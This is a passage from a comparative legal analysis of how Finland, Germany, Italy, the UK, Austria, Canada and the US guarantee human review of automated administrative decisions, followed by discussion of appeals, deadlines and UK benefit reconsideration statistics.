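According to the translation in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), the reviewing officer can amend the decision, annul it or reject the request, and can suspend enforcement during the review. The officer must give reasons that address the claims in the request, and the exceptions that sometimes let an authority omit its reasons do not apply. Under the same law, the authority has five years to correct a decision if the facts were clearly wrong or incomplete, or if new information emerges, though it can use new information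 only in favour of the person concerned. A housing applicant who found her son's lease after the deadline for requesting a review could still submit it, but if the authority refused to correct the decision, she could not appeal against that refusal.

### Finnish Customs

Finnish Customs made around 13.7 million decisions in 2024 and automated about 98 per cent of them, without using learning systems. With few exceptions, it automates a decision only when it accepts what the customer has declared or applied for. Otherwise, an official hears the customer and issues the decision. Customs does not automate the imposition of sanctions.

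This resembles Tahirí Moreno's proposal to let programs approve applications but leave refusals to people, and it shows that an authority can work this way on a very large scale. It suits customs particularly well because most traders declare goods correctly and want them released quickly. A benefits agency that refuses a tenth of its applicants would need far more officials to handle the same number of cases.

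At Customs, "accepting the claim" also covers accepting an import declaration, which usually results in a bill for the importer. If she mistakenly declares a value of 2,000 euros for goods worth 200, the program accepts the declaration and charges her too much. She then has good reason to complain even though her claim was accepted, so it is useful that people can generally ask Customs to review its automated decisions.

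Since January 2024, the Customs Act has allowed a program to grant that request when the customer presents a new claim or new evidence and Customs accepts the claim, or when a risk assessment shows that the request is clearly justified. An official must issue any decision that refuses the request or departs from it. The Finnish Government's draft bill for tax and customs, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), had already proposed departing from parts of the general rules.

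This helps the importer, who gets her money back sooner and loses nothing by not having a human involved. But it also shows that an ordinary statute can override the Finnish guarantee. The Administrative Procedure Act yields to any other law with a different rule, and the customs exception took effect eight months after the general ban on automated reviews. Parliament could pass a similar exception to let a program refuse a review, although the GDPR would then be a serious obstacle. In a statement to Parliament, a Finnish administrative court, the Hallinto-oikeus (2022), said that automated decisions are clearly unsuitable for appeals.

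A program can already act against the customer in a few situations. It can reject a request to invalidate an import declaration if the request arrives before Customs has made its clearance decision. It can also close a case when the customer misses a deadline. The customer cannot have that closure reviewed but can submit a new declaration.

### Citizens as quality controllers

A system that relies on appeals can be criticized for leaving citizens to check the program's decisions. The authority saves money on checking, and the people who received wrong decisions do that work unpaid, often while they are short of money. In the Affelnet case, for example, the parents found the zero, although the committee had the same data and the job of looking at them.

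The reply is that an appeal is not supposed to replace the authority's own checks. Finnish Customs takes some cases out of the automated process, at random or because of particular risks, and gives them to officials to test the quality of its decisions. Finnish authorities can also correct an error on their own initiative. The housing office could not have learned from sampling that the son had moved out. Only the family knew that, and when the applicant sends the lease, she is supplying the kind of fact that people have always had to supply themselves.

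Each side seems right about a different kind of mistake. The criticism is justified when the authority could have found the error in its own data, as with the zero or a misread rule, and a guaranteed appeal is a poor excuse for not checking. When the data itself is wrong, the authority depends on the person affected to correct it, but it could at least ask her before refusing, as Customs does. An applicant can correct the register much more easily by answering a question than by appealing a decision that has already cost her the rent money.

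### What the human must do

The French text restricts the basis of the appeal decision, which may not rest solely on an algorithm. The Finnish text concerns how the decision is made. An automated decision is one that no natural person has checked and approved, so a person must check and approve a review decision. The difference is clearer if the housing applicant appeals and sends her son's lease.

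| What happens to the appeal | France | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs again and its result goes out unread | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| An official runs the program again, gets the same result and signs | Unlawful, because the decision still rests only on the algorithm | Arguably checked and approved, but unlawful if the reasons ignore the lease |
| An official reads the lease, finds out where the son lives and decides | Lawful | Lawful |
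| A program reads the lease and grants the benefit | Unlawful, though nobody would complain | Unlawful, unless a special law allows it, as in customs |
| Nobody answers | Counts as a refusal after two months | Does not count as a refusal, so she has to wait |

The French wording does more to prevent an official from merely confirming the automated result, but the Finnish rules are better on most other points, because the review is free and covers the whole decision, and the official must give reasons that respond to what the applicant wrote.

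Neither text deals clearly with an official who gives the lease to an AI system, receives a well-written draft and signs it after a quick look. In France, Article 47 covers any automated processing, so it still applies if she relies on a second system instead of the first. But if she has also skimmed the lease, she can say that she did not rely on the draft alone. In Finland, she has approved the decision, and the dispute would be about whether she checked it. The Finnish law does not define checking, but it imposes a general duty to investigate each matter adequately, which an applicant could invoke after learning how little time the official had spent on the file.

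## Other national rules that bring a human into automated decisions

France and Finland allow automated decisions only if people can appeal to a human, but other countries involve people in other ways. Germany restricts what a program may decide and lets taxpayers ask for an official when they file their returns. Italian judges require a human to contribute to the decision itself. British law lets the person affected ask for a human, and Austria's government has proposed a stronger version of that right. Canada and the United States rely largely on instructions to their own agencies. How much these rules help the woman refused housing benefit depends mostly on when she discovers that the register still lists her son.

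### Germany: limits on what a program may decide

Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. The section, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when it must apply an open concept, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, and the courts largely accept its judgement.

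In Germany a lawmaker has to authorise automation through a legal provision, whereas in Spain the head of an agency can do so by resolution. The German provision can be very short. For example, the broadcasting rule *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters automate their fee notices and repeats the two conditions about discretion and assessment. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) lists fee notices and vehicle registration among the few practical examples outside tax law.

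Section 35a is weaker than it looks, because a more specific law can depart from it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe it as mainly a way to limit and warn the legislature. The states can also set different rules for their own authorities. Bavaria's 2022 digital law, for example, contains neither of Section 35a's conditions. It requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly and to offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find. For an applicant with a simple problem, being able to reach someone by telephone may be more useful than a ban on automating discretion.

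Section 35a would not apply to the housing applicant anyway, because German housing benefit belongs to social law, which has its own procedural code. Section 31a of that code lets a program decide as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not require a separate law for each benefit, and the number of cases that need an official can shrink as software improves.

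Both codes also require an authority that automates decisions to take account of facts a person reports if they matter to the case and the automatic procedure would not find them. German authorities have to investigate the facts themselves, and the legislature worried that a program would check only what its designers had thought of. If she writes in her application that her son moved out eight months ago, the authority cannot leave the matter to a program that reads only the register.

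But she has to write it, and people rarely think to mention someone who no longer lives with them. The two codes also do not specify how she should raise such a fact, and an online form might have no space for it. She would be safer if the form asked who lives in the flat. Her answer would then contradict the register, which is a good reason for an official to look at the case.

The general Act also contains an exception from 1976 that lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automatic equipment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the exception needs revising because modern technology makes it much easier to ask people for their views.

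### The free-text field in the German tax return

German taxpayers can have an official look at part of their tax return by making an entry in a designated field. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, a tax office may assess tax by program alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and such an entry counts as a reason. A taxpayer who isn't sure how to declare an unusual payment can describe it in that field, and an official has to deal with that part of the return before the office issues the assessment. The taxpayer does not have to show that the program would have made a mistake.

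Officials also look at returns that the tax office selects at random or that its risk management system flags. The criteria for flagging are confidential, so taxpayers cannot tell in advance whether an official will look at theirs. The free-text field is the only one of these routes that taxpayers control.

Most people want their refund quickly, and a return that waits for an official will probably take longer, so it seems unlikely that everyone would fill in the field and defeat the purpose of automation. A similar field would be easy to add to a benefit application. It would give the housing applicant a right to an official before the decision, and she could use it without knowing any law.

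It would still come too early for her if she learned of the mistake from the refusal letter. She would then have to file an ordinary objection, and neither section 35a nor section 31a states that a human must decide it. If her objection included the son's lease, that would be an obvious reason for an official to take over under section 31a. This is a sensible reading of the provision, but the provision contains no express guarantee like the Finnish one.

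### When a German authority skips the official

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars generally regard a decision automated without the legal basis that section 35a requires as unlawful but not void, so it takes effect unless someone has it set aside. Section 46 of the Act makes this harder, because a person cannot have a decision annulled merely for a procedural error that obviously made no difference to the result. Social law has a matching rule. The authority cannot repair the error by having an official approve the decision afterwards and has to start a new procedure. If the automated decision involved discretion, it is also wrong in substance and may be void.

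The lack of an official would therefore help the housing applicant mainly because the refusal was mistaken. If her son still lived with her, and the program had refused her correctly but without authorisation, German procedural law would probably leave the refusal in place. She would then have to rely on the GDPR's prohibition.

German authorities have so far made little use of full automation, and the more common risk is that an official signs whatever the system proposes. Huck (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law* that the federal government has operated autonomous AI agents in seventeen municipalities since March 2026, although section 35a was not designed for such systems. He points out that an official who signs an AI-generated draft without reviewing it meets the duty to give reasons only formally, because the reasons in the letter are not what persuaded her.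 Her signature may also take the decision outside section 35a, and the ban on automating discretion would then not apply.

Huck sees no coherent reform of German administrative law for AI. The federal government did, however, aim to put a bill amending the Administrative Procedure Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). The bill would extend the rule that an application counts as approved if the authority does not answer in time. More applications would then be approved without anyone having looked at them.

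### Italy: a requirement made by judges

Italy had no general statute on automated decisions when teachers began to challenge the algorithm that assigned them to schools, so the courts had to work out the rules. The regional administrative court in Lazio rejected the practice, holding that an algorithm could never provide the guarantees of a proper procedure. The Council of State disagreed in judgment 2270/2019. It accepted automation for standardised procedures that use verifiable data and involve no discretion, and saw it as a way to make the administration more efficient.

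According to Galetta and D'Ancona in *Italy*, that judgment accepted that a judge might have to be the first to make a "human" assessment of what the machine had done. A teacher sent to the wrong end of the country would then have had to sue before a person considered her case.

Eight months later, in Judgment 8472/2019, the Council of State relied on the GDPR to recognise a principle of "non-exclusivity", under which people have a right not to have a decision about them based solely on an automated process. An official must be able to check the result and then validate or refute it. The court repeated the principle in Judgment 881/2020, which also concerned teachers. In both judgments, it saw no reason to confine algorithms to bound powers, where the law leaves officials no discretion. Unlike Germany, Italy thus accepts automation of discretionary powers but requires a human even for simple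 decisions.

To check and refute a result, an official needs the data the program used, enough understanding of its rules to find the error, and the authority to replace its answer. Article 30 of Italy's Public Contracts Code of 2023 uses almost the same wording for procurement. Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that a contracting authority may need a specific person who can explain the algorithm to bidders, since an official who can explain a result can reasonably confirm or reject it.

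The judgments do not make clear how often this official has to act. They require a human contribution "capable of" checking the decision. On a strict reading, an official must examine every decision before it goes out, which would turn all automated decisions into assisted ones and undo most of the efficiency that the Council of State praised in 2270/2019. On a looser reading, an official only has to be available to examine any decision that someone questions. The looser reading makes more sense for tens of thousands of teacher assignments, but it gives the individual little more than an administrative appeal. The strict reading fits the wording better, because the human contribution has to be part of the decision-making process.

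The housing applicant could rely on non-exclusivity under either reading. Under the strict one, an official should have checked the refusal without her asking, and under the looser one, she can ask for a check once she has the letter. If the authority provides nobody to do this, it has acted unlawfully, and an administrative court can annul the refusal. Under an exception similar to the German one, Italian courts do not annul a bound decision for a procedural breach if its content plainly could not have been different, but her son's lease shows that this decision could have been.

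### What Law 132/2025 adds

In September 2025, Italy became the first European country to adopt a national law on AI, as Ferrari Zumbini notes. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 allows public authorities to use AI only to support their work. A person must keep the power to decide and remains "solely responsible" for the resulting measure. This puts non-exclusivity into statute in a stricter form, since an official who is merely available to answer complaints has hardly made the decision. Authorities must also keep the AI's use traceable, train their staff and make sure that people can find out how the AI works.

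Article 14 sets no procedure for asking to see the responsible person and no deadline for that person to reply. The applicant would still have to use the ordinary appeals and courts. The law also uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, so it does not cover a program that only adds up incomes and compares the total with a limit. For that program, the judgments remain the main source of her right to a human.

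Making one person solely responsible gives her a strong reason to check the system's work. But it is unfair if her superiors give her too many files to read, because she would answer for mistakes she had no time to find, while the people who chose the software and set her workload would not.

### The United Kingdom: a human on request

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The new rules took effect in February 2026. They drop the general prohibition on automated decisions and keep restrictions mainly for sensitive data, such as health data. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and is made without "meaningful human involvement", the organisation must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

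These safeguards cover both public authorities and companies, so a British benefit applicant clearly has the same right to a human as a phone company's customer, a point disputed in EU law. She can use this right once she has been refused, but she can't insist that an official look at her application beforehand. Ferrari Zumbini adds that the common law does not always require a human decision-maker either, though it requires enough human control to ensure fairness and respect for human rights.

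The Act does not specify what the official has to look at, or require her to take a new decision. The previous law was more precise. Under section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, an authority that relied on legal authorisation to automate a decision had to notify the person in writing, and the person then had a month to ask it to reconsider, or to take a new decision that was not based solely on automated processing. The 2025 Act repealed that section. Benefit applicants kept a right to human intervention but lost a clear procedure for using it. Ministers can fill some of the gaps by regulation, for example by adding safeguards or describing what counts as meaningful involvement.

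If the authority ignores her request, she can complain to the Information Commissioner or ask a court to order compliance, and she may be able to claim compensation. But to get a decision on whether she qualifies for the benefit, she needs to use the separate benefits procedure, which usually begins with mandatory reconsideration. As in the EU, a letter asking only for human intervention might not count as a request for reconsideration.

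### Austria: a proposal to let people refuse automation

Austria's general procedure law currently requires a person to approve every written decision, although special laws allow some exceptions. A 2026 government draft would allow full automation of matters that the highest competent authority has listed in an ordinance. The draft's explanatory notes, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, describe two ways for a person to get a human decision instead.

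A person can object to full automation at the start of the procedure, and an official will then decide her case. If she does not object, or does not realise that she should, she can still bring a *Vorstellung* (a remonstrance) against the automated decision. This removes the decision, and an official must make a new one. Someone facing a demand for payment would benefit at once, because the demand disappears. The housing applicant's application would be reopened, but she would receive no money until the official had decided it.

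The remonstrance in the Austrian draft is close to what the French and Finnish rules guarantee. It is better in one respect, because it would put the applicant back where she was before the program refused her, whereas a French or Finnish refusal stays in force while the reviewing officer considers the appeal. It is also more useful to her than the German free-text field, because she could use it after learning from the refusal letter what had gone wrong.

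The draft also treats unauthorised automation more severely than German law does. If no ordinance or special law allowed the authority to automate the matter, the refusal would have no legal effect, because nobody had approved it. The authority would also have six months to change its own unlawful automated decisions under one version of the draft, or three months to change any of its automated decisions under another.

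Austria would accept some automation of discretion, particularly where the authority can decide in advance how to use it. According to the notes, if a program applies written rules, the head of the authority can approve the program, and every result then follows from that approval. This reasoning is harder to apply to a system that learns, because whoever approves it does not know all the results in advance.

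The government has since put a bill to parliament that also contains the new section on automated decisions. The digital rights group epicenter.works objects in *Beilage Offener Brief* that the bill leaves the choice of areas to an ordinance and does not exclude matters sensitive for fundamental rights. The right to refuse automation only partly answers this objection, since the people affected in the most sensitive areas may be the least likely to exercise it.

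### Canada: more human involvement where more is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. Since 2019 it has applied both to systems that make administrative decisions and to systems that help officials make them. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an official sign the decision, which removes much of the argument about whether the official really made it.

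Before using a system, the department answers a long questionnaire about its purpose, its data and its likely effects. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. These range from level I, where decisions have little effect and any effect is brief and reversible, to level IV, where the effects are very serious and cannot be undone. A system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At level III or IV, people must take part at specified points and a human must make the final decision.

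Whether a human decides thus depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on whether the law leaves the authority a choice. This seems a better test for someone in the housing applicant's position. Her case involves no discretion, so the German and Spanish limits on automating discretion don't protect her, but losing several months' rent money is serious. The scoring is difficult, however. A department could reasonably put a housing benefit at level II, since it can pay the arrears once it has found the mistake. It could also argue for level III, since an evicted family will not get its flat back. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a lower score saves it staff time.

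At level II, the applicant could not insist on human involvement before the refusal. The department would have to explain how and why the decision was made, and tell her about any recourse available to her. The directive does not create an appeal where the law on the benefit provides none, and it does not require a human to decide an existing appeal.

A department that breaches the directive answers mainly to the Treasury Board. The applicant could ask a court to review the refusal as unfair or unreasonable and cite the breach in her argument, but the directive does not give her an enforceable right to have a person involved. The directive also binds only federal departments, while provinces and cities run much of Canada's housing assistance.

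### The United States: a policy on AI and older rights to a hearing

American federal policy also takes the form of instructions to agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the use of AI. The new one has special rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI used for decisions on important federal benefits, including access to public housing, is presumed to be high-impact.

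Agencies must give people affected by such decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal against negative effects, "when appropriate". Agencies may use an existing appeal process for this. They had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

Ferrari Zumbini describes the 2025 framework as reducing human oversight for the sake of efficiency. This is true of the policy as a whole, but the duty to offer human review and an appeal remained after the change of administration. Agencies no longer have to notify the people concerned, which weakens the appeal as well, since people may not know that AI was used.

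The memorandum would probably not help the housing applicant, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Even if it covered the system, she would have trouble enforcing it in court because it is an internal instruction.

Older housing law helps her more than the AI policy does. If a local housing agency rejects someone's application for a federal rent voucher, federal regulations require it to give brief reasons and offer an informal review. The reviewer cannot be the person who made or approved the decision, or that person's subordinate. The applicant can object in writing or in person. Although the regulation does not mention automation, she could therefore insist on a human after the refusal, no matter what software the agency had used, and could go to court if the agency denied her the review.

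### K.W. v. Armstrong: what a human hearing needs

American courts can also use the constitutional guarantee of due process, which tends to protect people who already receive a benefit more firmly than new applicants. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over their care, which was paid for by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state assessed each person's needs and used a formula to turn the results into an annual budget. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not properly explain why. At first, the state treated the formula as a trade secret.

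In 2016 a federal court held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. Its developers had discarded a large part of their data as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on the rest. The court required the state to test the formula regularly, give the people affected access to the assessment tool, and provide a suitable representative for those who needed help to challenge their budgets.

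The representative's job was to help the person argue, not to decide the case. Medicaid recipients already had a right to a hearing before an impartial official, so on paper Idaho offered more than Spain guarantees now. But a recipient who could not see how the state had scored her needs could not show the official which score was wrong, and many recipients could not have presented such an argument on their own.

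The housing applicant could manage without a representative if the refusal letter listed her son's wages, since she would only have to send the lease. A person with a severe disability and a complicated care budget could not, and a right to a human reviewer may do little for her unless somebody also helps her use it. The Idaho recipients got that help only after a lawsuit that began in 2012, four years before the ruling.

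## From administrative appeal to court: order, deadlines and what the judge reviews

A legislature that wants a human to review automated decisions must also decide how that review relates to the courts. It can require people to appeal inside the administration before they sue, let them choose, or offer no internal appeal, in which case a judge may be the first person to look at the case. The law can require authorities to offer everyone an appeal to a human without requiring people to use it before going to court.

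### One tax penalty under different laws

*Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026) compares how eleven legal systems would treat an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin. A program that looks for signs of fraud in historical data has flagged her, and the tax authority demands extra tax and a penalty for 2022, although her income and tax were the same as the year before. The authority can explain the demand only by pointing to the program. The comparison is based on answers from national experts, published by Zußner and Wang (2026) and their fellow contributors in *Case 5*.

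| Country | Appeal inside the administration | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| France | Compulsory; the authority has six months to decide | Cancel or reduce the tax |
| Germany | Compulsory; full review | Annul the demand and set the correct tax |
| Netherlands | Compulsory; fresh review | Order a new decision, with instructions |
| United Kingdom | A request to reconsider before suing | Quash the demand; the authority decides again |
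| China | Optional; a higher authority reviews legality and reasonableness | Quash the demand |
| Austria | None, according to De Bellis | Decide the case itself |

De Bellis concludes that Mrs Lupin could get the penalty annulled in every system, so the main differences are how long this takes and who looks at her case first. De Bellis describes the British pre-court stage as compulsory, but it is an informal exchange meant to save the cost of a lawsuit. It offers much less than a German objection, which an official has to decide.

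The entry for Austria is too strong. Under section 262 of the Austrian Federal Fiscal Code, the tax office normally issues a preliminary decision on a complaint, and a taxpayer who is still dissatisfied can then insist that the court decide. An official may therefore correct the tax demand before a judge sees it.

In Germany, Mrs Lupin would need to bring two challenges. She would object to the tax demand at the tax office, but the fraud allegation is handled separately. If the office fines her and she contests the fine, a criminal court decides the case, and the program's flag has no value as evidence there.

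These rules concern tax, and a country may treat benefits differently. In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and the other contributors considered a situation in which a platform had blocked a restaurant owner's online application for a pandemic bonus. The German experts write that, in such a case, only some federal states provide for an objection before going to court. Whether anyone in the administration has to reconsider could therefore depend on where the owner lives.

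The applicant may not know that she has something to appeal. According to Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, a real Dutch case inspired this one. The platform told the applicant that she was not eligible, gave no reasons and would not let her correct or resubmit the form. German law allows an objection only against a binding decision, and an authority could argue that the screen only gave her information. If so, she has nothing to contest yet, but if the screen was a binding decision, the time for an appeal may have started when she closed the browser. An authority can avoid this problem by sending a formal refusal that states its reasons and the deadline for an appeal.

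### Arguments for and against compulsion

The main argument for requiring an objection before court is that the authority can correct mistakes early. Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink, the Dutch contributors to *Case 5*, report that several studies find the compulsory objection valuable for this reason. A faulty program can issue many wrong decisions before the first court judgment, but objections begin to arrive within weeks. This helps only if somebody compares the objections, since twenty officials who each correct one file may never notice that the same rule caused all twenty mistakes.

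An internal appeal can also produce an explanation for the judge to review. Mrs Lupin's demand contains no reasons. In France, an official who rejects her claim, even in part, has to explain why. Spanish tax law similarly requires a reasoned decision on every appeal. A German court could get the explanation without an internal appeal, because it has to investigate the facts and would order the tax office to show its calculations. But the tax office could have done that work sooner and at less cost.

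An optional appeal offers these benefits too, but only when people use it. Making the appeal compulsory changes the behaviour of people who would otherwise have gone straight to court. This group is probably small where lawsuits are expensive and much larger where a tribunal is free and easy to use. They must then wait for an answer from an authority they no longer trust, perhaps after paying the disputed sum, and some will give up before they reach court.

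### Mandatory reconsideration in the United Kingdom

The British benefits system provides some of the best figures on how a compulsory stage works. A claimant who disagrees with a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) usually has a month to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration". She can appeal to an independent tribunal only after the department has reconsidered.

The most detailed figures concern the Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. According to DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a healthcare professional assesses the claimant and recommends a score, and a case manager at the department then decides. The figures therefore show how officials review their colleagues' decisions, and are only indirect evidence about the review of automated ones.

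DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025, after an assessment, through reconsideration and appeal:

| | First decisions on a claim | Later reviews of an award |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Reconsideration changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Claimant appealed after reconsideration | 34% | 37% |
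| Department gave way before the hearing | 19% of appeals | 45% of appeals |
| Tribunal found for the claimant | 65% of hearings | 80% of hearings |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% of all decisions | 1% of all decisions |

When officials reconsidered first decisions, they changed about one award in six, and the tribunal then overturned about two thirds of the decisions it heard. The gap may partly reflect weak reconsideration, but people with strong cases are also more likely to persist, and some bring new evidence. UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn, the minister answered 3 per cent. That figure is also correct, but it is a share of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed and no tribunal checked. Neither percentage shows how many of the original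 decisions were wrong.

On these figures, reconsideration changed roughly 110,000 first decisions, and tribunal hearings overturned about as many. The department changed nearly 50,000 more after claimants had appealed but before the hearing. Reconsideration therefore spared many people an appeal. But the department could evidently change those 50,000 decisions without a judge, and it did so only after the claimants had appealed. New evidence probably explains some of these cases but seems unlikely to explain them all.

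Roughly three in five people whose award was unchanged after reconsideration had not appealed by March 2026. Some will have found the department's explanation convincing, and others will have given up. The department's researchers interviewed 37 claimants about the earlier step, asking for reconsideration, including 20 who had not asked. Some of the 20 were satisfied with their award, while others were exhausted or thought that asking would change nothing. One did not remember reading that a challenge was possible. Each compulsory stage is another point at which people in this position may drop out.

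### How long people wait

The median time for completed PIP reconsiderations of new claims fell from 87 days in October 2025 to 79 in January and 43 in April 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, which reproduces a minister's answer, links the improvement to additional decision-making staff. A claimant's wait therefore depends heavily on how many officials the department assigns to the work.

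*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, an older report by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, describes lost requests and waits of up to six months in cases about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Some claimants asked repeatedly and got an answer only after they complained officially. Someone who cannot appeal until the department answers is in a worse position than a Spanish applicant, who can treat silence as a refusal and sue.

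The backlog remains large. In October 2026, 88,500 Universal Credit and 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were outstanding, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). At the department's pace in the quarter to April, the PIP cases alone would take about ten weeks to clear.

The tribunal is slower still. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the benefit and child support cases it closed between April and June were 37 weeks old on average, and that about 129,000 cases were still open. A typical reconsideration adds about six weeks to that wait. Abolishing reconsideration might save claimants less than six weeks, because the extra appeals could lengthen the tribunal's queue. People asked for 74,000 PIP reconsiderations in the quarter to April, while the tribunal closes about 31,000 cases a quarter across all benefits. If half of those people had gone straight to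 the tribunal, their appeals alone would have outnumbered the cases it closes in a quarter.

This is a good reason for having an internal stage, and for making it compulsory while the tribunal is so overloaded, but it does not justify making people wait indefinitely. Letting claimants appeal if they have had no answer after a fixed period would protect them from lost requests and still let the department correct most of the decisions it is going to correct.

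### Which mistakes officials correct

The table above leaves out refusals that the department issues before any assessment, for example because a claimant has not returned a form in time. In the five years to April 2026, officials changed the award in 28 per cent of all PIP reconsiderations. They changed only 16 per cent of first decisions made after an assessment, so they must have changed a much larger share of refusals issued before one. A rough calculation from the published totals suggests more than 40 per cent.

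DWP describes refusals for missed deadlines as automatic, although this may mean only that officials apply a fixed rule. These refusals are more like the housing case than like a dispute about how far someone can walk. A claimant who was in hospital when the form arrived can prove it, and the reviewing officer can accept the proof without disagreeing with anyone's judgement.

German tax objections suggest the same pattern. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022) reports that tax offices closed 2.98 million objections in 2021. They granted relief in 63.4 per cent of them, taxpayers withdrew 19.8 per cent, and most of the rest ended in a formal decision. Not every success means the office had made a mistake, because a taxpayer can use an objection to send a receipt she had left out of her return. But the relief rate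 does show that officials often change a result when they get missing information like the son's lease.

Most of the German assessments were probably not automated either. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, 12.61 per cent of income tax cases went through automatically in 2022 and 15.93 per cent in 2024, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The national figures on objections do not separate automated cases from the rest.

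Universal Credit is closer to automated administration, because a computer system calculates monthly payments from the earnings that employers report. Successful reconsiderations rose from 50,000 in 2019–20 to 110,000 in 2024–25, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. These figures don't give a success rate without the number of requests, and they do not separate disputes about the computer's calculations from disputes about officials' decisions. Claimants won 45 per cent of Universal Credit tribunal hearings between April and June 2026, compared with 67 per cent for PIP.

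How officials carry out the review may matter more than whether the law requires it. In 2019, the department began contacting some PIP claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. The department did not run this as an experiment, so other changes may have contributed. Even so, a telephone call is an inexpensive way to learn about a claimant's circumstances, such as a son having moved out.

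### Paying, or going without, during the appeal

A compulsory appeal is harder to justify if the person has to pay while she waits. In Germany, an objection does not stop collection of the disputed tax. But under section 361 of the Fiscal Code, the tax office can suspend payment, and it should do so on request if it has serious doubts about the demand's lawfulness or if payment would cause undue hardship. A demand that nobody can explain should raise such doubts. French taxpayers can ask to defer a disputed payment under Article L. 277 of the tax procedure code, though they may have to provide security for larger sums.

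Suspending a refusal does not give the housing applicant any money, so she would need provisional benefits while an official considers her appeal. The authority would then have to recover the money from people who lose, many of whom could not repay it. A short deadline for the appeal would limit these sums.

In *R (Connor) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the High Court in London considered a sickness benefit that claimants could receive during a tribunal appeal but not during the compulsory reconsideration that came before it. The court held that, for those claimants, the compulsory stage was a disproportionate obstacle to reaching the tribunal. It objected to the combination of a compulsory stage, no deadline for the department and no payments in the meantime. A legislature could remove that combination and still require reconsideration first.

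### The decision that the judge examines

If an official has decided an appeal, the court may examine the official's decision, the program's original decision or both together. In the Netherlands, the official makes a fresh decision on the objection, based on the facts at that time, and the court examines that decision. A German court examines the original decision in the form it took after the objection. In either country, a judge could read why the official had rejected the lease. If the authority never answers and the law treats its silence as a refusal, the judge has only the program's reasons.

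Whether a proper human appeal cures a defect in the automated decision depends on the defect. An official can correct a wrong fact by making a new decision with the right one, and can supply missing reasons. In the Netherlands, the judge may also let the authority repair its reasoning while the case is pending, a procedure known as the administrative loop. This avoids a second lawsuit, but the person has had to appeal, and perhaps sue, just to find out why they owe money. Reasons added afterwards are convincing only if the official has worked out the tax or benefit herself and is not just defending a result she cannot reproduce.

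An appeal cannot so easily repair automation that the law did not allow. German scholars think an official's later approval does not make such a decision lawful. China's law on administrative penalties raises a similar difficulty because it requires authorities to check records from electronic monitoring equipment before using them as evidence. Xixin Wang, the Chinese contributor to *Case 5*, applies this rule by analogy to Mrs Lupin's case and argues that a reviewing authority or a court could quash a penalty that no human had verified.

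EU law has a stricter example in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), where the CJEU considered the automated analysis of communications data to detect terrorism. The court required a person to re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities acted against anyone. In the EU part of *Case 1*, Leonardo Parona relies on this judgment to discuss the blocked bonus application. Applying it to ordinary benefits would mean that an appeal after a refusal always came too late, which seems to stretch the judgment too far. The case concerned the surveillance of whole populations, and Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions with safeguards that can operate afterwards. The AI Act contains no general ban on fully automated decisions, although De Bellis goes further than Parona and describes them as unlawful under it.

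### Whether the court can settle the case

Mrs Lupin wants the judge to decide how much tax she owes. A German tax court can do this because the amount is not a matter of discretion. It investigates the facts itself and does not accept the program's flag as sufficient justification. It would not hear her if she asked only for an explanation without challenging the demand. A French tax court can cancel or reduce the tax, and she could win there even though the secrecy of fraud investigations would prevent her from seeing the program's source code.

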